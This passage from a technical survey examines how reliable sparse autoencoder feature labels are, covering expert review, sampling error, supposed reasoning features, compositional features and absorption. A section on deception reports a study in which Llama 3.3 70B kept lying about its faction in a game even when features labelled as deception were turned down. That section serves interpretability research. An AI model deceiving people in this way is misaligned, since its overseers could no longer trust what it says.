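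The experts first compared pairs of features with similar directions, then decided whether each feature's labels fitted its examples, and finally looked for the cause of each bad label. Each judgement took about a minute or less. At every stage, the classifier learned from these judgements and categorised the features the experts had not inspected. The system first showed the experts typical features, then those with the least certain classifications.

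Comparing pairs of features revealed incoherent splitting, where the boundary between the two is arbitrary. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature.

In the three sessions, 51%, 46% and 45% of the features ended up classed as well explained, nearly all of them by the classifier. The experts themselves placed only 41, 40 and 61 features in that category, and the system had not chosen those at random. The percentages are therefore rough extrapolations.

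To check the quality of the results, one of the researchers spent about eight hours categorising the 233 features that at least one expert had fully diagnosed. The researcher did not see the experts' answers, but did consult the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which had categorised the same features independently. Kim and colleagues then calculated an F1 score for each of the five categories and averaged the scores. This average, called macro-F1, gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Accuracy would mostly reflect the common categories, since only 27 of the 233 features had labels that missed a shared pattern.

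| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic rule based on scores | 0.36 |
| One expert's session, including the classifier's decisions | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts' sessions combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts' sessions combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's own judgements only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's decisions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

A single session did little better than the automatic rule, mainly because the classifier extended the expert's judgements badly. The group's 0.62 is much higher, but it is about what each expert achieved on the features they had inspected themselves. Combining the sessions helped because at least one expert had judged each of the 233 features, and those judgements could replace the classifier's guesses. Across the three sessions, this corrected a net 158 categories, while majority voting corrected only nine more. To get good results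 for a whole dictionary, experts would have to inspect many more features or the classifier would have to improve.

The rule and the experts made different mistakes. The rule recognised only 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts recognised between 67% and 87%, depending on the session. The rule was better at accepting good labels, accepting 84% of the well-explained features compared with 55% to 75% in the experts' sessions. All of these figures measure agreement with one researcher's view, on a set that contains many difficult cases.

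The experts also differed from one another, mostly over how strict to be when deciding whether a feature had a coherent pattern. On the features that more than one of them inspected, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. Differences in strictness may be one reason hand checks produce such different totals. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a check of 200 randomly drawn Gemma Scope 2 features, of which 155 had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had accurate labels. That is 11.5% of the sample, far below the 45% to 51% from DECODE. The studies also used different dictionaries, so a fault rate from one may not hold for another.

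Reading the labels before the examples can lead a checker to reject good labels. One expert in the DECODE study began with the summary of the labels, which for one feature was "missing". The word made the expert expect something too narrow, so the expert found few matches in the examples and marked the labels as bad. The expert reversed the decision after looking more closely and seeing that the examples did express the idea, in phrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two other features. The two experts who began with the examples did not have this problem. Three people are too few to show how common this anchoring effect is, but hiding the labels until the checker has read the examples takes no extra effort.

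DECODE offers only a fixed set of examples for each feature. These left some questions unanswered for another expert, who wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would fire.

### How much a small sample can show

Parkhamchuk and Payne found faults in 19 of 50 labels, but another 50 from the same dictionary would probably have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of fault rates compatible with the result. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

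$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed fault rate, $n$ is the number of labels and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.38$ and $n = 50$, this becomes

$$\frac{0.418 \pm 0.140}{1.077}$$

or about 26% to 52%. The true rate could therefore be a quarter or a half, even if the 50 features were a perfect random sample and every judgement was correct.

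These types of fault occur, but the ranges for their separate rates are too wide to rank them reliably by frequency. Seven unrecognised output features in 50 give a range of 7% to 26%, and two false labels give 1% to 13%.

A sample without any faults also leaves room for many. If a share $p$ of all labels is faulty, the probability that $n$ random labels are all good is $(1-p)^n$. The highest fault rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

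$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$.

| Labels checked, all good | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a person checks 30 labels and finds no faults, nearly one label in ten could still be faulty. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would be more than 1,500 labels.

Comparing two labelling methods requires even larger samples. Suppose a new method lowers the fault rate from 38% to 28%. With a separate sample for each method, researchers would need to check about 340 labels per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Checking both methods on the same features usually reduces this number. The calculation accounts only for random variation in which features are sampled. A larger sample would not correct for a checker who is too strict or who misses faults.

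### When an argument rests on one label

A particular label can be unreliable even when the average fault rate is low, because researchers rarely pick features at random. They tend to search for a concept and read the features whose labels mention it, which also turns up features wrongly labelled with that concept.

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features and 10% of its labels are wrong. Ten features track deception, and nine of them have labels that mention it. If one in a thousand of the 10,000 wrong labels mentions deception by mistake, searching the labels for deception returns nine correct results and ten incorrect ones. More than half of the results are mislabelled, even though only 10% of the dictionary is. This problem can be worse for rarer concepts.

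The average also combines easy and hard features. A dictionary with many single-token features can have a low fault rate even if most of its labels for abstract features are wrong. Arguments about what a model intends or believes usually depend on abstract features, whose labels are probably wrong more often than the overall rate suggests. The risk of error grows when an argument needs several labels to be right. If five labels each have a 90% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

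Researchers can check every feature that their argument uses instead of relying on the average. This is usually far less work than surveying a dictionary. They should also look at how strongly each feature fires on the text they are studying, because a label that fits strong activations may not fit weak ones.

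## Abstract features: when the label names a word pattern or the wrong idea

A label for an apparently abstract feature can be wrong in two opposite ways. It may name a word when the feature tracks a broader idea, or an idea when the feature only tracks a word. There are four main causes:

- The excerpts are too short to show the property.
- The examples share surface words, which offer an easier label.
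- No short phrase exists for the property.
- The feature was never abstract, and only its label is.

These causes need different remedies. For example, longer excerpts may reveal a property that shorter ones left out, but they won't help if the feature responds to only one word.

### Properties that don't fit in an excerpt

Delphi gives the explainer 32 tokens at a time, or roughly two dozen English words. Some properties can't appear in so little text. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the question, and whether a speaker has changed their mind depends on what they said earlier. A feature for contradictions might fire on an ordinary sentence that conflicts with an earlier one, and an explainer that received only the second sentence would probably label the feature with that sentence's topic or grammar.

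One remedy is to train the autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation (one user message or one model reply), as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) did in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. Suppose an enthusiastic tone adds 0.5 along its own direction at every token of a 200-token reply, and one unusual word adds 5 at a single token. At that token, the word's contribution is ten times the tone's. In the average, the tone still contributes 0.5 but the word contributes only 5/200 = 0.025, so the tone's contribution is twenty times the word's.

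Der and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as the subject model and had Claude label each feature from its 25 strongest examples. In one test reply, the subject model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct answer is 88. The ordinary autoencoder's active features had labels about digits and numerical reasoning, but none about the mistake. The turn-averaged autoencoder had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". A hybrid autoencoder that learns both kinds of feature also had an active feature with a label about incorrect answers.

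The researchers picked this example by hand because it showed a clear contrast. The label could also be wrong in a way that longer text doesn't fix. If the subject model nearly always fails at such puzzles, the feature may respond to the puzzles rather than the errors, and its strongest examples would look the same either way. Changing 95 to 88 and checking whether the feature still fires would help settle this.

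Averaging also loses local detail. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged autoencoder to reconstruct individual tokens, its error was larger than if it had always output zero. The autoencoder can therefore supplement an ordinary dictionary but not replace it.

Other designs capture information at scales between a single token and a whole turn. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary in which some features learn to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens, while the rest can capture token-specific detail. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses one set of features for each step of a model's reasoning. A small classifier used these features to predict whether a step was correct, and was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. The classifier used many features together, so this result doesn't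 show that any single feature deserves the label "correct step".

### Surface words that offer an easier label

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of backtracking, which means giving up one approach and trying another, to illustrate the problem of surface words. The word "wait" doesn't reliably indicate backtracking, since it is absent from "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking, and appears in "Please wait by the entrance", which doesn't.

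Suppose a feature really tracks backtracking, and 80% of the texts that activate it contain "wait". If an explainer receives five of these texts, there is a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance that all five contain "wait". With Delphi's 40 examples, about eight would lack the word. But Delphi's instructions allow the explainer to ignore uninformative examples, and it may treat these eight as uninformative.

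The resulting label, "the word 'wait'", could score well. In a detection test with 100 active and 100 random passages, a scorer using it would classify 80 of the active passages correctly. If no random passage contained "wait", it would also classify all 100 random passages correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. The correct label could score lower if the scorer sometimes failed to recognise backtracking. As with the broad "stop" label, lowering the wrong label's score would require near-miss negatives, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

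In a real example from Parkhamchuk and Payne, a feature for recorded evidence is easy to mistake for a feature for the word "video".

### Labels that sound more abstract than the feature

Neuronpedia's label for the "forever" feature, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", shows the opposite error. Explainers may make it because their instructions ask for a general pattern. Wang and colleagues, who wanted labels for whole passages, told their explainer to name a topic, domain, style, intent or function and not to look for a trigger token. An explainer that follows these instructions can't give the label "the word 'wait'", even when that is the correct label.

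Wang and colleagues also estimated how many features are abstract. They drew 1,000 features at random from each of several dictionaries for Qwen3.5 9B. For each feature, a language model read ten passages that strongly activated it. A feature counted as abstract if at least six passages shared an idea or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, fully explained the pattern. Only 17.2% of features in a standard dictionary met this test, compared with 34.8% in a dictionary trained on average activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens.

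Because so few features are abstract, an explainer with even a moderate error rate will produce many misleading labels. Suppose it gives an abstract label to every feature that passed and to 20% of those that failed. In the standard dictionary, 17.2% of all features would have a justified abstract label and $0.20 \times 82.8\% \approx 16.6\%$ would have an unjustified one, so nearly half of the abstract labels would be unjustified.

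### A search for reasoning features

The most thorough study of this problem concerns reasoning. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activations on worked-out solutions with activations on other text. But worked-out solutions also use particular words, such as "wait" and "let", and a feature for those words would show the same difference. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features found this way really track reasoning. They set three criteria:

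- Specificity: the feature activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- No spurious correlation: it does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the text but keeps the reasoning.

To find candidates, the researchers took 1,000 samples of reasoning and 1,000 samples of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long. The reasoning came either from difficult mathematics problems or from questions on many subjects. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each sample and compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

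$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They then kept the 100 features with the largest $d$. They repeated the procedure for 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and selection measure, covering six open models.

#### Injecting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature in the reasoning samples. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary text and measured how much the feature's activation rose, again using Cohen's $d$. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words, and kept the largest effect for each feature. They classed an increase of at least 0.8 as strong, 0.5 to 0.8 as partial and 0.2 to 0.5 as weak.

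The paper's headline result is that between 45% and 90% of candidates responded at least weakly across the 14 main combinations. The appendices extend this range to between 43% and 96%. The totals for the 1,400 candidates in the main combinations are as follows.

| Response to injected words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Strong | 44% |
| Partial | 12% |
| Weak | 18% |
| None | 26% |

Fewer than half of the candidates therefore responded strongly. In the two Gemma 2 models, no more than 8% did.

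Even when a feature responds strongly to the injected words, the words alone may not reproduce its full activation. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, injecting them into ordinary text raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But median activation rose from 26 to 69, so a typical feature was still far below its level on real reasoning text, where the median was 144.

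#### Counterexamples written by a model

Features that did not respond to injected words could still depend on style or sentence structure. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 such features from each main combination, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's strongest tokens and examples, and it proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of the examples that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

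The researchers ran these texts through the subject model. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum recorded on reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop once it had three of each. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

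None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. None of the 117 features examined from three other models qualified either.

One feature of Gemma 3 4B activated on a worked arithmetic problem in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, so "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". Gemini's explanation was that the feature responds to a style of first-person writing with words like "first", "next" and "effectively". The feature activated strongly on "I first comprehensively organized the server racks", which involves no reasoning, but not on a paraphrase of the problem that begins "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic".

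### Why sparsity can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an autoencoder might learn the typical words of reasoning and miss the rest. They write the activation vector on a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that all the texts share, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It has $k-1$ coordinates, along directions at right angles to $\mathbf{v}_1$ and to each other, and each coordinate is normally distributed with variance $1/(k-1)$. The squared length of $\mathbf{g}$ therefore averages 1, and $b$ sets the overall strength of the varied component.

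The autoencoder's task is to represent $\mathbf{h}$ with a code $\mathbf{z}$ that has few large entries. In this model it chooses the code that minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the $k$ directions, $\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each coordinate can be treated separately. The best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and coordinates smaller than that become zero.

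The cue is a single coordinate, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied component loses up to $\lambda/2$ in each of its $k-1$ coordinates. These coordinates also get smaller as their number grows, because each has a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. Dividing $\lambda/2$ by this standard deviation gives

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

A larger $u$ means that fewer coordinates survive. The theorem limits the expected share of the varied component's squared length that the code retains:

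$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2\right]}{b^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The proof also contains an exact formula for this share, $2\left[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\varphi(u)\right]$, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The table shows both for $\lambda/b = 0.5$.

| Varied directions ($k-1$) | $u$ | Upper bound on the retained share | Exact share |
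|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |
| 400 | 5 | 0.00006% | 0.000004% |

If the cue is as strong as the varied component ($a = b$), the code keeps 75% of the cue's strength in every row, which is 56% of the cue's squared length. With 400 varied directions, the code keeps almost nothing else.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest activations. The retained share is then at most

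$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$$

For $K = 10$ and 1,000 varied directions, this is about 17%.

The model simplifies a real autoencoder in several ways. It assumes that the dictionary already contains exactly the right directions, all at right angles to each other, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn its directions and has more of them than the space has dimensions. It also assumes the best possible code, while a real encoder computes activations in a single step. Finally, it assumes that differences between texts are spread evenly in all directions, which is unlikely for real texts.

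A more important assumption is that pieces of reasoning have only the cue in common. If the subject model had a direction for reasoning itself, with a steady strength on every piece of reasoning, the autoencoder could retain it as easily as the cue. The theorem assumes there is no such direction, so it isn't evidence that there is none. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

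### How much the negative result rules out

The criteria are strict, so a feature that usually tracked reasoning could still fail if Gemini found a few counterexamples in up to 50 attempts of each kind. Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on a feature already known to be abstract, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass.

Some counterexamples are also open to dispute. The paraphrase of the sticker problem keeps the calculation but describes the solution from outside instead of working through it in the first person. One false positive for another feature begins "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach". Gemini counted this as text without reasoning, though many people would call it planning. A feature for first-person planning could fail this test and still be abstract, in which case "reasoning" would be the wrong label for it.

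The length of the samples may have influenced which features became candidates. An appendix describes the samples as truncated to 64 tokens, which would leave mostly the openings of long solutions. A feature for returning to an earlier assumption would have little to respond to in such a short sample. Many of the patterns Gemini found are typical of openings, such as "Let's break down" and "The problem asks".

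The study also covers only features selected by contrast. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that a feature could respond to both a cue and reasoning. Their small steering experiment doesn't settle either possibility. They strongly amplified three features, and accuracy on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably damaged the model's output in general.

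Contrast is also a poor guide to a feature's effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how a feature's activity varies with a behaviour does not generally determine the effect of changing the feature. In an example they picked after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a selection method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

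Despite these limits, "reasoning" is not a safe label for a feature found by contrast. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes three features that were especially active in a model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model used much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the required box. They concluded that the same features encode both reasoning and formatting. Ma and colleagues' results suggest a simpler possibility, that the features track what written mathematics looks like.

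### The right topic but the wrong idea

An abstract label can also be ambiguous. "Deception" might mean that a feature fires on text about deceit, or that it fires when the model is deceiving someone. An explainer that receives only examples of text about deceit can't tell whether the feature also tracks the model's own behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

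*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a case in which this difference may have mattered. Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it lied about its faction. The researchers searched for features with labels about deception, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned those features down and up, but the model kept lying. They suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the autoencoder may have missed the mechanism behind the lying. The labels could also correctly describe the text that activates the features, while the features have nothing to do with the model's own lies.

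### Evidence that some features are abstract

Some features do respond to the same thing in very different forms. Templeton and colleagues found many that respond to a concept in several languages, and some that also respond to images. Although they trained their autoencoders only on text, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on pictures of the bridge, which a word pattern can't explain.

Templeton and colleagues' systematic test of specificity is weaker evidence. Claude 3 Opus rated texts on which a feature was active, from 0 if the described concept was irrelevant to the text to 3 if the description cleanly matched the active part. High ratings show that the concept is usually present when the feature fires. The test doesn't measure how often the concept appears without the feature firing, so a feature that detects only one common phrase for the concept could get a 3 every time. They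 also chose features with straightforward meanings for this test, and noted that more abstract ones are harder to assess.

Their hand-written tests of the code-error feature come closer to meeting Ma and colleagues' second and third criteria. But they wrote only a handful of these tests and did not search for counterexamples as persistently as Gemini did.

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), another group at Anthropic, looked for features shared by different kinds of drawing made from text. In *Circuits Updates*, they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Their main finding, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, is that the same feature activates for eyes in a face drawn with keyboard characters, in SVG (a code for describing images) and in prose in various languages. These forms share hardly any tokens. The features also depend on the rest of the drawing,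 so a shape has to be in the right place to count as an eye.

Eyes and bridges are physical things, whereas Ma and colleagues were looking for a process. Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on processes. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose the best feature and kept 100 for testing. A language model then wrote two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and one that kept cue words but removed the reasoning. They counted a feature as detecting a passage if its activation exceeded a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents reached.

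After rewriting removed the cue words from the passages, the backtracking feature from the dictionary trained on chunks still detected 66% of them. The features from two token-level dictionaries detected less than 5%, no better than the false-positive rate they were allowed on unrelated text.

Backtracking is the most striking of the five cases, and the overall results are less clear. Wang and colleagues measured how often a feature detected the reasoning in passages without cue words and how often it correctly rejected passages with only cue words, then averaged the two rates across all five kinds of reasoning. A feature that never fired would score 50%. The token-level dictionaries scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of another chunk-level design scored between 59% and 64%. The comparison also favoured the chunk-level dictionaries, because the researchers deliberately put words that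 activated the token-level features into the passages with only cue words.

These results are compatible with Ma and colleagues' findings. A dictionary can contain features that detect a kind of reasoning even in new wording, but standard training on single tokens seems to produce them only rarely.

### Features that people can recognise but not name

A feature may be coherent and abstract but have no short phrase that describes what it tracks. Label scores can't distinguish such a feature from an incoherent one, because both get poor labels. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even without being able to explain the difference. For example, people can often recognise a writer's style without being able to describe it.

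The paper's odd-one-out test shows people five texts, one of which activates a different feature from the rest. The odd text has about as many marked tokens as the others, so counting the marks doesn't help. The conference version covers 105 features from a very small model with 135 million parameters. People found the odd text 64% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

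The results suggest that missing words were not usually the problem. If they were, many features would be easy for people to sort but have low-scoring labels. People's sorting accuracy correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, so the features they could sort mostly had usable labels too. The correlation with detection scores was only 0.48, which leaves more room for exceptions. Larger models may also have more features that are hard to name.

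The test is more useful for diagnosing a single feature. If people sort its examples easily but several explainers fail to produce a good label, either the labels are at fault or no short phrase describes the feature. If people can't sort the examples either, the feature may be incoherent, or it may depend on text outside the excerpt, since this test also uses 32-token excerpts.

Success at spotting the odd text doesn't show that a feature is abstract. A feature for the word "wait" would be very easy to sort. The odd text is also usually about something else, so a vague sense of the topic may be enough. Paulo and Belrose did the human sorting themselves. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features they both judged, but each feature had only three to five questions.

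Some features may be hard to label briefly because their meaning changes with activation strength. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same feature, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest. The model identified the weak one 51% of the time. A short label that fits the strong examples may therefore miss something the weak ones share. A longer description or a set of examples could cover both, but neither is as easy to search or to use in an argument.

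## Compositional features: combinations, exceptions and relations

Most compositional conditions are easy to state once they are known. Finding every part of a condition is harder, because the texts that activate a feature rarely show which of their properties matter.

### Kinds of composition

A condition of the form "A and B" often means "A in context B". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and repeatedly found ones that depend on context. Their example is colour words in political writing, a condition that fits "Green Party" but not "green apple". Explainers sometimes list many instances of A instead of stating the condition, as in the 89-word label that Parkhamchuk and Payne found.

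A feature of the form "A or B" fires when either part is present. The parts may share a meaning, as "so far" and "to date" do, or they may be unrelated. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that responds to clothing and to the name "Ernest". No single category covers both, so a one-phrase label will be either too narrow or false. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that can give a feature several descriptions, along with a score for how well they capture distinct concepts.

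An "A except C" feature fires on A unless C is also present. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes one neuron in an image model as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Some features depend on how the parts of a text relate to each other. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a list of words can't describe a feature that fires only when an animal attacks a person. Word order isn't enough either, because "the man was bitten by the dog" reverses the order but keeps the roles. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for functions that perform addition also depends on a relation, in this case between a name and code elsewhere. In a model that compares two sentences, Mu and Andreas found neurons that respond when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't.

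Knowing which concepts are present isn't enough to know how they are related. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, give each concept in an image prompt its own block of numbers, with the same values in every prompt. This lets them combine concepts that never occurred together in training. But a prompt with a blond woman sitting and a dark-haired woman standing would get the same numbers if the women swapped poses, unless the dictionary had separate entries for combinations such as "blond woman sitting".

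Finally, a concept may be spread over several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Each of these features can have a correct label, but none of the labels can be "punctuation", so only a description of the whole group would cover the concept.

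### What the examples leave open

Suppose a feature fires on "return" only in legal text. Four labels would fit everything that activates it. The table shows which kinds of passage should activate the feature under each label.

| Label | Legal text with "return" | Other text with "return" | Legal text without "return" | Other text without "return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "return" | yes | yes | no | no |
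| legal text | yes | no | yes | no |
| "return" in legal text | yes | no | no | no |
| "return" or legal text | yes | yes | yes | no |

All the activating passages belong in the first column, and nearly all random passages belong in the last. Within each of these columns, the four labels make the same prediction. A test on activating passages and random text therefore can't distinguish the labels unless the random text happens to include a passage from one of the middle columns.

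If non-legal uses of "return" occur in one passage in a thousand, 100 random passages will contain none about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100}$). The label "return" will then score the same as the true label. This is the same problem as with "years 2000 and 2001", except that the wrong label omits a condition instead of adding a case.

The same ambiguity arises when the explainer writes the label. Every excerpt contains both the word and the legal context, and the word stands out more because the prompt marks it.

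Exceptions are even harder to infer from activating examples, because the excepted case never appears in them. Suppose a feature fires on texts that contain A unless they also contain C, and 5% of all texts with A contain C. An explainer given 40 activating examples will see no C, so it would have to propose C as an exception without having seen it. Even then, the absence of C would be only weak evidence of an exception, because 40 random texts with A would also contain no C about 13% of the time ($0.95^{40}$).

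The activating texts for an "A or B" feature include examples of both, but the sample may contain only one kind. If B causes 10% of the feature's activations, ten randomly chosen examples will all show A about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

### Near-miss negatives

A near-miss negative is a text that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature. For a feature that activates on "return" in legal text, a sentence about returning a library book and a contract clause without the word are both near misses. The next table gives the detection scores of the four labels on 100 activating passages and different sets of 100 non-activating ones, assuming that the scorer applies each label perfectly.

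| Label | 100 unrelated passages | 50 unrelated, 50 non-legal with "return" | 50 unrelated, 25 non-legal with "return", 25 legal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return" | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| legal text | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| "return" in legal text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "return" or legal text | 100% | 75% | 75% |

With 50 near misses of one kind, "return" loses 25 points, but "legal text" still has a perfect score. The test needs both kinds to single out the true label. When a condition has several parts that must all be present, the test needs near misses for each part, with only that part missing. For a relation, the near misses should contain the same words in different roles.

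Researchers can look for a missing condition without knowing it in advance. They collect passages that fit the current label, run them through the subject model and keep those that don't activate the feature. If the label is "return", most of these will be ordinary uses of the word, and an explainer can compare them with the activating examples to identify the legal context as the missing condition. Finding 50 such passages would mean searching about 50,000 random ones, which takes little compute for a keyword but much more for a condition that only a language model can recognise. A language model can also write near misses, as Gemini did when Ma, Liang and colleagues tested supposed reasoning features.

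Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead choose existing sentences by similarity. They report that these close negatives are more effective at proving labels wrong. The measure of similarity determines which errors the search can reveal. A search by topic would mostly find legal sentences without "return", while a search by shared words would find "return" in other settings.

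Scores from tests with near misses are not comparable with scores from random text, because the same label for the same feature can score 25 points lower with near misses. A near miss also doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. The feature may not activate because it has a condition that the label omits, or because the autoencoder represents that text with another feature.

### Feature splitting and absorption

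Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses this with sets. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs that activate the broad feature and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrower ones, then

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$$

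with almost no overlap between them. The pieces can be sensible categories. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) describes a broad feature for science, technology and research with a narrower feature for scientific disciplines beneath it. That one divides again, into a feature for text containing the word "science" or "scientists" and a feature for names of disciplines such as "biology" and "physics". The last two are about the same subject, but a correct label for one has to describe a word pattern and a correct label for the other has to describe a category.

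Absorption is an asymmetric form of splitting in which a narrower feature fires in place of a broad one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives India and Asia as an example. Every mention of India is also about Asia, so the autoencoder may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified the problem by testing whether features could detect the first letter of a word. Anyone can check a word's first letter, so they could measure precision and recall exactly. They ran the test on more than 200 Gemma Scope dictionaries.

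To detect splitting, they trained a simple classifier that could use only $k$ features and increased $k$ one at a time. For the letter L, the F1 score rose sharply when the classifier could use two features instead of one, so the dictionary had divided "begins with L" between two features. For N, a second feature made little difference. To detect absorption, they looked for words that the letter's main features missed but another feature covered. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

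Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench. Their version trains a classifier on the subject model's activations to find a direction for each letter, then looks for words that the classifier recognises but the main features miss. If another active feature contributes enough along the letter's direction, it counts as having absorbed the word. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature for S fires on seven of ten words that start with S and other features cover the remaining three, so recall is 70% and absorption is 30%. Researchers still have to decide how large the contribution must be. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the top contributor to account for at least 40% of the vector's component along the letter's direction. It also extends the test from first letters to families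 of concepts, for which the right answers are usually less clear.

#### Why sparsity rewards exceptions

A small calculation shows why training produces such gaps. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for the meaning of "short". Suppose both have length 1, they are at right angles, and the subject model's activation on "short" is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An alternative is to give the "short" feature the direction

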